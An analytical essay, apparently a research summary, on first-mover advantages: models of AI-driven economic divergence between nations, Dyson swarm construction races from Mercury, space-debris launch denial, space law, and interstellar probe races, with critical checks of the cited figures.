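These have the same form as before, with μ in place of ρ and c − μ in place of b. The gaps therefore close if βμ is smaller than a(c − μ), which is also the condition in Appendix A. For example, suppose a = 0.1, c = 0.2 and β = 0.2. If μ is 0.05, βμ is 0.010 and a(c − μ) is 0.015, so the gaps close. If μ is 0.08, they are 0.016 and 0.012, so the gaps grow.

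Scarce hardware can protect a follower because it limits how much the leader learns from using AI. But once the leader reinvests enough of its extra income, the shortage gives it what Sytsma calls a hardware moat, because the follower cannot afford to build as fast.

The fourth case combines scarce hardware with slow capital, and Appendix A gives a longer list of conditions for it. If technology corrects itself, these conditions reduce to the same inequality as with fast capital. Slow capital delays the divergence in income but doesn't prevent it.

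The leader's advantage can grow without an *intelligence explosion*, Sytsma's term for a negative a, which means a technology gap widens on its own. In one of his examples, AI is no more productive than a person and all three gaps would shrink on their own at 0.2 a year, but both cross-feedbacks are 0.9 and μ is 0.1. The gaps grow whether hardware is plentiful (0.81 against 0.04) or scarce (0.09 against 0.02). Over 20 years, the leader's income advantage becomes comparable to the one in Sytsma's intelligence-explosion example. Copying erodes the leader's technology advantage, but learning and reinvestment rebuild it faster.

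### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the real values of most of these terms, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges above and simulated each race over 20 years. He ran 4,000 races, half with fast capital and half with slow. The outside advantages lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months.

The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 2,024 races (51%). To reach that ratio in 20 years from equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. A leader that far ahead that spends a tenth of its income on hardware spends ten times the follower's entire income.

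The share of races that reached 100:1 rose from 39% with slow capital and a three-month advantage to 62% with fast capital and a two-year advantage. The share that converged was between 20% and 24% in every group, as the stability test implies, because outside advantages affect the size of the gaps but not whether they close.

In the remaining 28% of races, the gap was growing slowly. After 20 years, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. Sytsma counts these races as decisive economic advantages because they fail the stability test, although a 30% lead leaves a follower plenty of room to respond.

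Technology reinforced itself in 1,942 (96%) of the races that reached 100:1. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the loop between technology and deployment alone drove two. Races that began with that loop usually ran short of hardware as deployment grew, and reinvestment then took over. Sytsma's summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to 100:1 of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest races took about three years.

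### Attempts to stop the leader

Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. He modelled two responses and kept each in place for the rest of the 20 years. *Full-stack denial* restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure, which slows its research and hardware investment. *Ecosystem containment* uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of races in which each response kept the leader's income below 100 times the follower's.

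| Response | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 67% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a 100:1 ratio, it delayed that ratio by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one.

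Much of this difference follows from how strong Sytsma assumed the responses to be. Even strong denial raises a, the self-correction rate of technology, by only 0.06, and a can be as low as −0.5. If a is −0.3, strong denial raises it to −0.24 and the gap still grows. The figures for races without an explosion also come from only about 80 runs.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with Sytsma's definition of a decisive economic advantage, under which the follower has no workable response, because strong denial succeeded in 93% of the races without an explosion. The stability test only checks whether the gaps grow when nobody intervenes. The follower's ability to stop them depends on means that the model leaves out. For example, a country with a fifth of its rival's income may not control the supply chains that its rival depends on.

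Delay made the responses less effective. Under strong denial, about 25% of the races with an intelligence explosion stayed below 100:1 if the follower acted early, compared with 12% if it waited until the ratio was 5:1. Early action helps mainly because it has longer to work. If the income gap grows by 30% a year and a response slows this to 20%, acting at 2:1 postpones a ratio of 100:1 by about three years, acting at 5:1 by less than two years, and acting at 50:1 by three months. Sytsma instead attributes the benefit to feedback loops that are not yet fully engaged when gaps are small, but in his equations the feedback rates are the same at every size, except when hardware becomes scarce.

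Sytsma concludes that early, weak action works better than late, strong action. The results support this less well for races without an explosion. In those races, strong denial worked about equally well across the early starting points, and at 5:1 it succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

The 51% share depends on the ranges Sytsma chose, above all the range for a, so it is not the probability of a decisive economic advantage. He presents the simulations as a way to explore uncertainty. Because a runs from −0.5 to 0.3 and every value is equally likely, technology reinforces itself in five eighths of the draws, or about 2,500 races. Of these, 78% reached 100:1, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. If Sytsma had assumed that technology always corrects itself, the overall share would have been about 5% instead of 51%.

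The lower limit of −0.5 rests on a doubtful calculation. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software becomes about four times as efficient every year, a growth rate of 1.4. He assumes that automated research quadruples this rate, adding 4.2, and that an eighth of the extra growth lastingly widens the leader's gap over the follower, which comes to about 0.5 a year. But this is a fixed yearly amount, like the outside advantage φ, whereas the model multiplies it by the size of the gap. The two amounts are equal only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When it is 100 times as good, the model adds 2.3 a year instead of 0.5.

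Sytsma says that no comparable evidence exists for estimating the cross-feedbacks, so he let both vary from 0 to 1. When both are at the middle of that range, their product is 0.25, but the product of the self-correction rates is at most 0.11. The stability test gives convergence in only about 5% of draws from these ranges when hardware is plentiful and about 20% when it is scarce, so hardware shortages account for most of the convergence in the simulations.

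Current evidence doesn't settle whether technology reinforces itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test for AI progress as a whole, multiplying the strengths of the effects around each feedback loop and adding the results. It estimates that progress would accelerate without any growth in computing power or staff if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the estimated productivity gain per point has been roughly 9%, but it is rising.

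If progress did not accelerate in this way, the technology gap between two isolated economies on the same curve would not widen, and copying would narrow it. The estimate of 9% therefore suggests that a is not yet negative. Sytsma's model describes a later period, when AI can replace human labour and the feedback could be stronger.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap seems to be neither closing rapidly nor growing uncontrollably. However, it is not enough to measure the strength of the feedback, because American companies also have outside advantages, such as better access to chips.

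### Labour, constant rates and trade

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so a shortage of people never limits what additional AI workers can produce. In Appendix B of his report, he relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage remains possible. A lead in deployment adds less to output when AI does little of the work, but the result approaches that of the original model once AI does most of it.

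This reply applies only if AI and people are fairly good substitutes. If some tasks need people, as in Jones and Tonetti's "weak links", more AI brings ever smaller gains. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in the formula from Appendix B, AI and people are poor substitutes. If the follower then has AI equivalent to 10 workers per person and the leader has 1,000, the leader has only 10% more effective labour, despite a hundredfold lead in deployment.

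The model also keeps every feedback rate constant for 20 years, which Sytsma acknowledges is an approximation. Copying might speed up when the gap is large, because the follower has more to gain. The gap would then close in more of the races, and gaps that grow without limit in the current model would settle at a very large but finite size. Learning from deployment might also become stronger as AI improves, which would favour the leader.

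*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how much changing growth rates can matter in a race between two AI powers. In its model, the follower's research becomes more productive as its AI improves, and its computing power doubles every six months. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops. If both sides pause for two years while their computing power keeps growing, the same gap takes less than six months to close.

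Gan's follower also closes about 11% of the gap each month by copying. That is a rate of roughly 1.3 a year, over four times the fastest in Sytsma's range. If a were 1.3 and b were 0.2, cross-feedbacks of 0.5 each would no longer be enough to cause divergence when hardware is plentiful. Gan chose the rate to fit a scenario in which the follower catches up in a year, so it isn't a measurement either.

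Sytsma's model includes trade only indirectly, as part of the rates at which gaps correct themselves. He notes that trade in AI services, foreign investment and migration could each bring the two economies closer in ways these rates don't capture. But if the follower can import AI-made products cheaply, it may have less reason to develop its own AI.

The model has no third countries, so a follower cannot buy hardware elsewhere or form an alliance. Four followers, each with a fifth of the leader's income, would together have 80% of it. By pooling their hardware and research, they could reduce the leader's income advantage from 5:1 to 1.25:1.

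## Solar power and the race for the solar system

Nearly all of the Sun's energy misses Earth. A country or company that captured even a tiny part of that energy would have more power than all its rivals on Earth combined.

The usual proposal for capturing the Sun's energy is a *Dyson swarm*, a huge number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960. Because each collector follows its own orbit, nobody has to build a single giant structure. If machines can make collectors from material already in space, each new collector can supply power to make more. The swarm then grows exponentially until its builders run out of material or sunlight. A faster builder that starts late has to overtake its rival before that happens.

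### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a fully automated industry could turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm. Mercury is close to the Sun and made mostly of metal and silicate rock. Half its mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would come to 3.9 kg per square metre, enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They power mining machines and electromagnetic launchers, which throw material into space. Factories there turn it into collectors that beam power back to Mercury, where it lifts more material. Armstrong and Sandberg made these assumptions:

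- A third of the sunlight that a collector catches arrives at Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material. The rest goes into refining it or gets lost.
- Lifting one kilogram off Mercury takes about nine million joules.
- Half of the material is suitable for collectors.
- Processing the material and placing the collectors in orbit takes five years.

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector receives about 9,200 watts of sunlight, of which about 300 go into lifting material. That power can lift a kilogram every eight hours, so lifting the 7.8 kg needed for another square metre takes less than three days. In a year, each square metre can lift the material for about 137 more square metres.

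Energy is therefore plentiful, and the five years of processing are the bottleneck. If the swarm grows at a steady rate g, the collectors that lifted today's new material did so five years ago, when the swarm was smaller by a factor of e^(−5g). So

g = 137·e^(−5g)

The solution is g = 0.99 per year, which means the swarm doubles about every eight months. If processing took one year instead of five, it would double every ten weeks.

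Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years. Turning the final batch of material into collectors would take another five years. Growing from one square kilometre of collectors to the whole sphere takes about 55 doublings, or one every seven months over 31 years. The last four years contain almost seven doublings, so the machines would remove about 99% of the material in that time.

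The swarm becomes powerful long before then. People now use about 20 trillion watts, which 6,600 square kilometres of collectors would supply. A swarm that starts at one square kilometre and doubles every seven months reaches that size in less than eight years.

### What a head start is worth

An essayist on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, argues that one actor could take control of humanity's future at any of three stages: on Earth, through AI or self-replicating machines; in the solar system, with a Dyson swarm; or in the galaxy, by settling other stars first. The essayist thinks there is about a 70% chance that the first stage decides the outcome and a 30% chance that the second does, which leaves almost nothing for the third.

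The essayist expects construction of solar collectors to begin between 2035 and 2060, probably with material from asteroids. In the essay's model, which builds on the Mercury plan, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the second after 36 years. The first mover could then use lasers or missiles to destroy the second mover's collectors.

A simple doubling model gives similar results. In it, two builders start with equal arrays, grow equally fast and draw on the same pool. The table gives the leader's size ratio and its final share of the pool for two doubling times. Kokotajlo suggested the shorter time in a comment on the essay, calculating that at that rate an initial colony of a million tonnes could take Mercury apart in about four years.

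| Head start | Size ratio, doubling every 7 months | Leader's share | Size ratio, doubling every month | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1:1 | 52% | 2:1 | 67% |
| 6 months | 1.8:1 | 64% | 64:1 | 98% |
| 1 year | 3.3:1 | 77% | 4,096:1 | 99.98% |
| 4 years | 116:1 | 99.1% | about 280 trillion to 1 | almost 100% |

The essay's five-to-one ratio is equivalent to a 16-month head start at the slower pace. Under steady exponential growth, that ratio stays constant and only the absolute gap widens sharply in the final years, although the essayist attributes the imbalance to the feedback loop that "kicks in at the end".

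The essayist also argues that catching up soon becomes too expensive, because the investment needed to match the first mover rises from 80 times the original after four years to 150 times after five. The doubling model gives 116 times after four years, so the essay's figure is of a reasonable order of magnitude. However, with Armstrong and Sandberg's five-year processing time, there would be no new collectors in the first four years, so the essay's figures require faster processing or a loop that is already running.

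A follower can also catch up by building faster. Suppose it starts four years late with an array the size of the leader's first one, but doubles it every six months while the leader takes seven. It catches up 24 years after its own start, when more than 98% of the sunlight is still unclaimed, and ends up with about two thirds of the total. Because the race lasts 55 doublings, a modest difference in speed can outweigh the leader's 116-fold head start. If both sides begin with larger arrays, the race is shorter and the follower has less time to catch up.

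The essay's claim that 0.1% of a swarm would produce 700 million times Earth's output is wrong, though the error doesn't weaken the argument. A thousandth of the Sun's output of 3.8×10²⁶ watts is 3.8×10²³ watts, which is 19 billion times current human energy use, or 6 billion times if the collectors are one-third efficient. The full 3.8×10²³ watts is only about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. The essay is right that a builder with 0.1% of a swarm is over 80% of the way to a full one, measured in doublings, because only ten of the 55 remain.

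### The heat problem

The last doublings may be impossible on Mercury. The blogger thequantummilkman notes in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that power beamed to the planet ends up partly as heat, which the surface must radiate away. If Mercury received the Sun's entire output as heat, its surface would reach about 97,000 K, while the most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000 K.

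A surface radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a limit on temperature also limits the power that miners can use. The table gives the time needed to lift all of Mercury at several temperature limits, assuming, as the blogger does, that every joule of lifting produces a joule of heat.

| Maximum surface temperature | What happens there | Time to lift all of Mercury |
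|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant material melts | 53 years |
| 3,000 K | Iron and rock boil | 170 years |
| 2,000 K | Iron and rock melt | 850 years |
| 1,000 K | The ground stays solid | 14,000 years |

Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption that only a tenth of the power does the lifting, all these times would be nine times as long.

The blogger estimates that mining would reach the heat limit after about two decades. From then on, the swarm would grow by the same amount each year instead of doubling. The heat limit applies to all the miners on Mercury together, so a newcomer could work there only if the first miner slowed down. If each competitor had its own Mercury, a one-year lead would then be a 10% lead after ten years and a 2% lead after fifty.

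Asteroids avoid much of the problem because their gravity is weak and they are spread out, so they can shed heat more easily. The main asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, but half of that mass would still cover the sphere with an iron film 0.0036 mm thick. Armstrong and Sandberg thought the most likely design was a film about 0.001 mm thick on a network of struts. Mining asteroids would also give a latecomer thousands of separate places to start.

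The heat limit doesn't remove the first mover's military advantage. At 4,000 K, the power in use on Mercury would be roughly 10²¹ watts, about 50 million times what people use now.

A finished swarm also needs constant upkeep. Its collectors must orbit at many different angles to capture light in all directions, according to Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), which describes a paper by the astronomer Brian Lacki. Crossing orbits lead to collisions, and Lacki concludes that most swarms would break up within a few million years without maintenance (quoted in Project Dyson, 2026).

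### From a temporary lead to a permanent one

Writing for Forethought, Davidson argues that a country that is ahead only because of its technology could make its lead permanent by claiming the solar system's resources before others catch up. A share proportional to its output would be enough. Davidson leaves open whether it could claim more, for example whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the resources. Other countries would have strong reasons to resist, since a rival with that much energy could dominate them. The leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty.

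In the doubling model, if all countries start building at the same time and in proportion to their output, a 60:40 split stays at 60:40. Turning it into 90:10 means raising the ratio from 1.5 to 9, a factor of six, or 2.6 doublings. The larger country would therefore need a head start of 18 months if swarms double every seven months, or 11 weeks if they double every month. It could get one by starting early or by holding its rivals back.

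### Shading, hiding and blocking

The essayist suggests that a builder could shade its rivals' collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun. The rivals could respond by moving theirs closer still, until the collectors melted or took too many resources to cool.

This tactic doesn't favour the first mover. A flat collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun settles at about 530 K, and its temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of that distance. Collectors that can withstand 1,000 K could orbit at 28% of Mercury's distance, where surrounding the Sun takes only 8% as much collector area. This saves 3.6 doublings, or about two years at seven months each. A follower two years behind could therefore complete an inner swarm just as the leader completed the outer one, and intercept all the sunlight before it reached the leader's collectors. To prevent this, the leader would have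 to move inward first or stop the follower by force.

Concealment would give a first mover more time. The essayist points out that thin collectors are almost invisible edge-on, that the Sun blocks Earth's view of anything behind it, and that a builder could claim its panels were only powering an asteroid mine, but gives concealment only a 20% chance of working, and not for long. A commenter objected that nobody could develop self-replicating factories for deep space without a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide.

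However, a builder wouldn't need to hide for decades. About six years before completion, collectors spread evenly around the Sun would dim sunlight on Earth by 0.1%, roughly as much as it varies over the normal solar cycle. By then the swarm would deliver billions of times as much power as people use now. To respond in time, rivals would have to notice the first few thousand square kilometres of collectors.

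A first mover might also try to stop others from leaving Earth. Fin Moorhouse examined one method in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). Someone could send self-sustaining robotic industry into space and then fill low Earth orbit with fragments. At orbital speeds, a fragment a millimetre across can disable a spacecraft. The expected number of lethal collisions per launch is

E = n·σ·v·T

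where n is the number of fragments per cubic metre, σ the rocket's cross-section, v the speed of the fragments relative to the rocket and T the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is e^(−E). A rocket crosses the main debris zone in about eight minutes, so at present Moorhouse expects one lethal collision in two million launches. Even after a runaway chain of accidental collisions, the pessimistic estimate for E is 0.25, and 78% of rockets would get through.

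Deliberately released debris could be much worse. If E were 10, a rival would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance of getting one through. Moorhouse puts the debris needed at about 6,000 tons, or 40 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket. This seems to be a unit conversion error, because Moorhouse's formula gives 59 million kilograms, which is 59,000 tonnes or about 400 flights. All payloads launched in 2024 totaled about 2,000 tons.

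Even the larger figure assumes that every fragment has the ideal size and destroys whatever it hits. Moorhouse expects the real requirement to be 10 to 1,000 times higher. Rockets could also carry shields like those on the International Space Station, where a thin outer sheet shatters each fragment and a second wall absorbs the pieces. Other countries would notice hundreds of launches full of sand or ball bearings, and could attack the launch sites or send up their own spacecraft before the debris blocked the way. Launching debris from the Moon would be safer from attack, but the debris would take months to reach low orbit or need fuelled vehicles to slow it down.

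Moorhouse concludes that debris probably could not block launches except under worst-case assumptions. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* leaves open whether there are better ways to block them, such as those that armed forces may be considering for shooting down missiles just after launch. A blockade would only need to be temporary. Grains of sand fall out of orbit within months, but if swarms double every month, an 11-week blockade is enough to turn a 60:40 split into 90:10.

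### Whether the race would start evenly

Kokotajlo doubts that any power would get a year's head start. He argues that anyone who can build self-replicating industry in space can probably build it on Earth too, so every power with the technology would start growing as fast as it could. Waiting a year would be like the United States choosing not to grow for a century.

The essayist replied that countries might make different choices. A weaker country could put everything into space while stronger ones competed on Earth, or it might already have mines and factories in orbit. Kokotajlo's argument is convincing against leads that come from rivals hesitating, but it doesn't rule out leads that come from having the technology first. If one country gets self-replicating factories six months before its rival, and they double every month, it will have 64 times as many as it started with by the time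 the rival gets its first ones.

Davidson suggested in the same discussion that the contest may be decided before anyone builds a swarm, because economies still have room to grow on Earth. The sunlight that reaches Earth is almost 9,000 times current human energy use, which leaves room for 13 doublings. If growth accelerates with size, as in Davidson's hyperbolic model, a country that starts with 60% of output is about 50 times as large as the rest of the world once it has grown a hundredfold. It would then dominate before it needed to expand into space. If growth is exponential, the country still has 60% of output when it runs out of room on Earth, so the race to capture the Sun's energy matters a great deal.

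### Who may own what

The basic law of space is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Article II bars countries from appropriating outer space or a celestial body "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means", and Article I gives every country free access to all areas of celestial bodies. But Article VIII lets owners keep the objects they launch into space or build on a celestial body, and no article explicitly covers mined material.

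A 2015 US law, now part of *National and Commercial Space Programs*, entitles US citizens who recover an asteroid or space resource to own, use and sell it, subject to the country's international obligations. According to PolicyRisk, American law also disclaims sovereignty and exclusive rights over any celestial body. A 2020 executive order rejects the view of space as a "global commons". It also rejects the Moon Agreement, a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies that few countries have ratified.

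An article in The Space Review disputes this reading of the Outer Space Treaty. It concludes that the treaty's ban on appropriation covers companies too, because Article VI makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space.

NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), a set of principles for civil space exploration, supports the American position. Its signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Vietnam became the 78th country to sign in October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The accords are a political commitment rather than a binding treaty. They apply to civil space agencies working on the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids and in certain nearby orbits, but do not list Mercury or orbits around the Sun.

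The accords also let countries declare safety zones around their operations, where others should give notice and coordinate before starting work. The zones must be reasonable in size, end when the operation ends and respect free access. A signatory therefore can't use one to reserve an asteroid it isn't working on.

On the American reading of the Outer Space Treaty, nobody can own an intact asteroid, but whoever mines it first owns everything they take out. Machines that can consume a whole asteroid would therefore give their owner what amounts to an exclusive claim to it. Sunlight has even less protection. A country that expects its solar collectors to interfere harmfully with another country's activities must consult that country first, but the other country has no veto. The treaty's right to inspect foreign installations covers those on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not collectors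 in open space.

The essayist goes further and calls it completely legal to seize power with a Dyson swarm. This is too strong, since Article I also requires countries to use space for the benefit of all, and a complete swarm would darken Earth unless its builders left a gap. But the treaty has no court or police to enforce that duty, and any country can leave it by giving one year's notice. If a country's swarm doubled every month, it could grow 4,096-fold before the withdrawal took effect.

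## Probes racing from one solar system

A group that controls part of the Sun's energy could use it to send probes to other stars. Each probe would carry machines that mine whatever they find, build an industry and launch more probes. If two groups send probes from the same solar system to the same stars, and each star goes to whoever reaches it first, then which group gets each star depends on the travel times.

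### How far a head start reaches

Suppose the leader's probes travel at speed v1, and the follower's leave h years later at the higher speed v2. The leader covers a distance L in L/v1 years. The follower gets there h + L/v2 years after the leader's launch. They arrive together when

L/v1 = h + L/v2

L = h·v1·v2/(v2 − v1)

If the leader has a 100-year head start at half the speed of light (0.5c) and the follower travels at 0.6c, the follower catches up at a distance of 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.1, or 300 light-years. Both probes reach that distance 600 years after the leader's launch, and the follower reaches every star beyond it first.

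In a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, almost all the stars are further away than that. But the follower can't go faster than light, and at v2 = c the formula becomes h·v1/(1 − v1). Even a follower at light speed needs 100 light-years to cancel a 100-year head start if the leader travels at 0.5c, 900 light-years at 0.9c, and 99,900 light-years at 0.999c. A leader that travels close to the speed of light can therefore stay ahead across the whole galaxy.

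### When to launch if ships keep improving

A group that sends a slow ship risks being passed on the way by a faster one that left later. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an incentive trap, because travellers who always expect a faster ship may never leave. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) postulates that whenever a probe leaves, a later one will reach the destination sooner. Kennedy's *wait calculation* shows that this stops being true for probes that leave after a certain date.

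Suppose the trip takes τ0 years with today's ships, and speeds grow at a constant rate r. A ship that leaves in t years arrives after

T = t + τ0·e^(−rt)

Each year of waiting shortens the travel time by a fraction r. Waiting therefore leads to an earlier arrival as long as the trip would take more than 1/r years, and the best time to leave is when it would take exactly 1/r years.

Kennedy's example is Barnard's Star, six light-years away. At 150 km per second, roughly ten times the speed of present probes, the trip would take 12,000 years, according to Centauri Dreams. If speeds double every 100 years, 1/r is 144 years. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's answer, which is to wait about 635 years and then travel for 145. That ship arrives in year 780. By the same formula, a ship that leaves in year 500 arrives in year 875, and one that leaves in year 800 arrives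 in year 847. (Kennedy gives the growth rate as 1.4% a year. This fits the example if it refers to energy, since speed rises only with the square root of energy.)

The best time to leave depends heavily on how fast top speeds grow. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found that they grew 4.7% a year between an 1804 steam locomotive and the space probe Voyager 1, doubling every 15 years. At that rate, the best time to leave is when the trip would take about 22 years. For Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, that requires a speed of about 20% of the speed of light.

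Heller doesn't claim that this growth will continue, and no probe launched since Voyager 1 in 1977 has left the solar system at a higher speed. Had speeds kept doubling every 15 years, a new probe would now be almost ten times as fast as Voyager 1.

As ships approach the speed of light, there is less to gain by waiting for faster ones. A ship that travels at 0.9c reaches a star 100 light-years away in 111 years. Light takes 100 years, so a faster ship could save at most 11 years, and it makes no sense to wait longer than that for one. At 0.99c, the most it could save is one year. The possible saving grows with distance, however. Sandberg (2018) calculates in *Space races* that on a trip of a billion light-years, a gain of one billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. Groups bound for distant galaxies may therefore have reason to wait until their technology can improve no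 further.

Kennedy's calculation also assumes that ships improve whether or not anyone launches them. One commenter on Centauri Dreams objected that people have to build slower ships to learn how to build faster ones. If so, the faster ships might never be built if everyone waited for them.

Kennedy (2013), in *The Wait Calculation*, treats the departure date as a serious risk for competing missions, because a ship that leaves at the best time arrives before those that leave earlier or later. This holds for groups with the same technology. A group whose ships improve faster than its rival's has a different best date, and it may not know its rival's best date.

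### Fewer probes or slower probes

Sandberg's report is about groups whose technology has stopped improving because they can already do everything physics allows. They can convert matter entirely into energy, so a group can use any material it owns as either probes or fuel.

Suppose a group has resources of mass R, makes a fraction f into probes and turns the rest into energy. The fuel yields (1 − f)·R·c². Accelerating the probes takes (γ − 1)·f·R·c², where γ is the ratio of a moving object's total energy to its energy at rest, equal to 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Setting the two amounts equal gives γ = 1/f, and therefore

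v = c·√(1 − f²)

| Share of resources made into probes | Speed | Time to travel 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60c | 1,667 years |
| 60% | 0.80c | 1,250 years |
| 30% | 0.95c | 1,048 years |
| 10% | 0.995c | 1,005 years |

Going from 60% to 30% halves the number of probes and saves about 200 years, but going on to 10% cuts the remaining probes by two thirds and saves only 43 more years.

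Suppose two groups launch at the same time, one with 80 units of resources and the other with 20. If each makes ten units of probes and sends them to the same stars, the Lorentz factor γ is 8 for the richer group and 2 for the poorer. The richer group's probes travel at 0.99c and the poorer group's at 0.87c, so the richer group reaches every star first.

The poorer group could instead make only one unit of probes and send them to a tenth of the stars. Its probes would then travel at a γ of 20, fast enough to win those stars if the richer group sticks to its plan. But if the richer group knows which stars its rival has chosen, it can use 21 units to reach them first. Its other 59 units are enough to send probes to the remaining stars, uncontested, at almost 0.99c. Sandberg concludes that when each side can see the other's plans, the group with more resources wins completely.

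Secrecy gives the poorer group a chance, because its rival has to guess which targets to defend. Sandberg expects both sides to choose targets partly at random. The richer group also has to learn of the plan before the launch, or very soon after. At a γ of 20, the poorer group's probes travel at 0.9987c. By the overtaking formula, even a light-speed response that left a year later would catch them only after about 800 light-years.

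### When both sides reach the same top speed

More resources stop helping once probes can't safely go any faster. At high speed, the thin gas between the stars hits a probe like a particle beam. Sandberg calculates that the gas delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre at 0.87c, and that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c. A long, thin probe could go faster. Dust collisions set another speed limit, which is lower for lighter probes.

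Probes also have to brake at their destination. To land one kilogram after travelling at 0.87c, a probe with a perfect matter-to-energy rocket has to start braking with a mass of 3.7 kilograms. With a fusion rocket, Sandberg's formula gives about 64,000 kilograms. At 0.5c, the fusion rocket needs about 100 kilograms. Groups that can't convert matter fully into energy may therefore have to travel much more slowly, unless they can brake in some other way.

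If both sides travel at the same top speed, whoever launches first arrives first, barring accidents. Sandberg notes that this makes launching early more tempting and could lead groups to gamble on probes that will probably fail. A richer group can launch more of them. If each probe has a 10% chance of surviving the trip, one probe gives a 10% chance of reaching the star, and 20 give an 88% chance.

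Sending probes at close to the speed of light may take only a small share of a solar system's energy. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small probes at this speed to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy beyond it. If it takes one hour's output, a group that captures 80% of the sunlight can collect the energy in 75 minutes, while a group with 20% needs five hours. Four times the resources would then give the first group a head start of less than four hours.

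### Gathering resources before the long trip

When resources do limit speed, a poorer group can try to collect more on the way. In Sandberg's example, two groups race to a target 200 light-years away. The richer group starts with 80% of a solar system's resources and travels at 0.83c, so it arrives after 240 years. The poorer group has the other 20%, travels at 0.55c and would need 361 years.

The poorer group settles nearby stars before heading for the target. Sandberg assumes each cubic light-year contains 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources. The group's resources therefore grow with the cube of time, from about a third of a solar system after five years to almost five after 12 years, which is six times what the richer group started with. The poorer group then uses everything it has to launch at more than 98% of the speed of light, and arrives 214 years after the race began.

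The best time for this second launch, by Sandberg's formula, is after about 12 years. A group that gathers for less than seven years is still too slow to win. If it gathers for more than 40, even light would arrive too late, because the last 200 light-years take at least 200 years.

The poorer group's success depends on how slow the richer group is. The speeds in the example imply probes that together weigh as much as a solar system, and Sandberg counts the energy needed to accelerate them but not the material to build them. If they weighed a tenth as much, the richer group would arrive after 201 years. The poorer group would have about one year to gather resources, which isn't enough to reach even the nearest star.

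The example also lets the poorer group use new resources as soon as it reaches them. Sandberg cites an earlier estimate that it takes about 40 years to put them to use. With that delay, the target would have to be at least 275 light-years away for the plan to succeed.

Both problems matter less over longer distances. On a trip of two million light-years, even the richer group with the lighter probes would arrive some 12,000 years after light, which leaves plenty of time to settle nearby stars first. The advantage disappears if both sides are already travelling at the highest safe speed.

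The richer group could also have prevented this manoeuvre. Its probes were faster from the start, so it could have claimed the nearby stars itself and then launched for the distant target. Sandberg calls its failure to do so a major strategic mistake. Claiming nearby stars first is a good plan for either group, but it lets the poorer group win only if the richer one doesn't do the same.

### Out of reach for good

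Over intergalactic distances, a leader may get so far ahead that nobody can ever catch up. The expansion of the universe is accelerating and carries distant galaxies away from us. Galaxies beyond the *reachability horizon* recede so fast that no ship launched now could ever reach them. Sandberg puts this horizon at 4.7 billion parsecs, or about 15 billion light-years. More galaxies cross it over time, so a group that leaves later can reach fewer of them.

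Sandberg points out that a group can escape its rivals permanently by settling beyond their horizon. It can do this even with slower ships, if its head start is large enough. A rough calculation shows how large. Let D be the distance to the horizon, measured on today's scale. A pursuer that travels at light speed loses one light-year of reach for every year it waits, so after h years it can reach only D − h. A leader that keeps up a speed of v, as a fraction of c, can reach v·D. The leader can therefore get out of reach if

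h > (1 − v)·D

At 0.99c, the head start would have to be about 150 million years. If both sides travel at practically the speed of light, any head start is enough, but it secures only the outermost galaxies. A group that waits a century loses about one fifty-millionth of the volume it could have reached. That is still around 200 trillion stars, based on Sandberg's figure of 10²² stars in the reachable universe.

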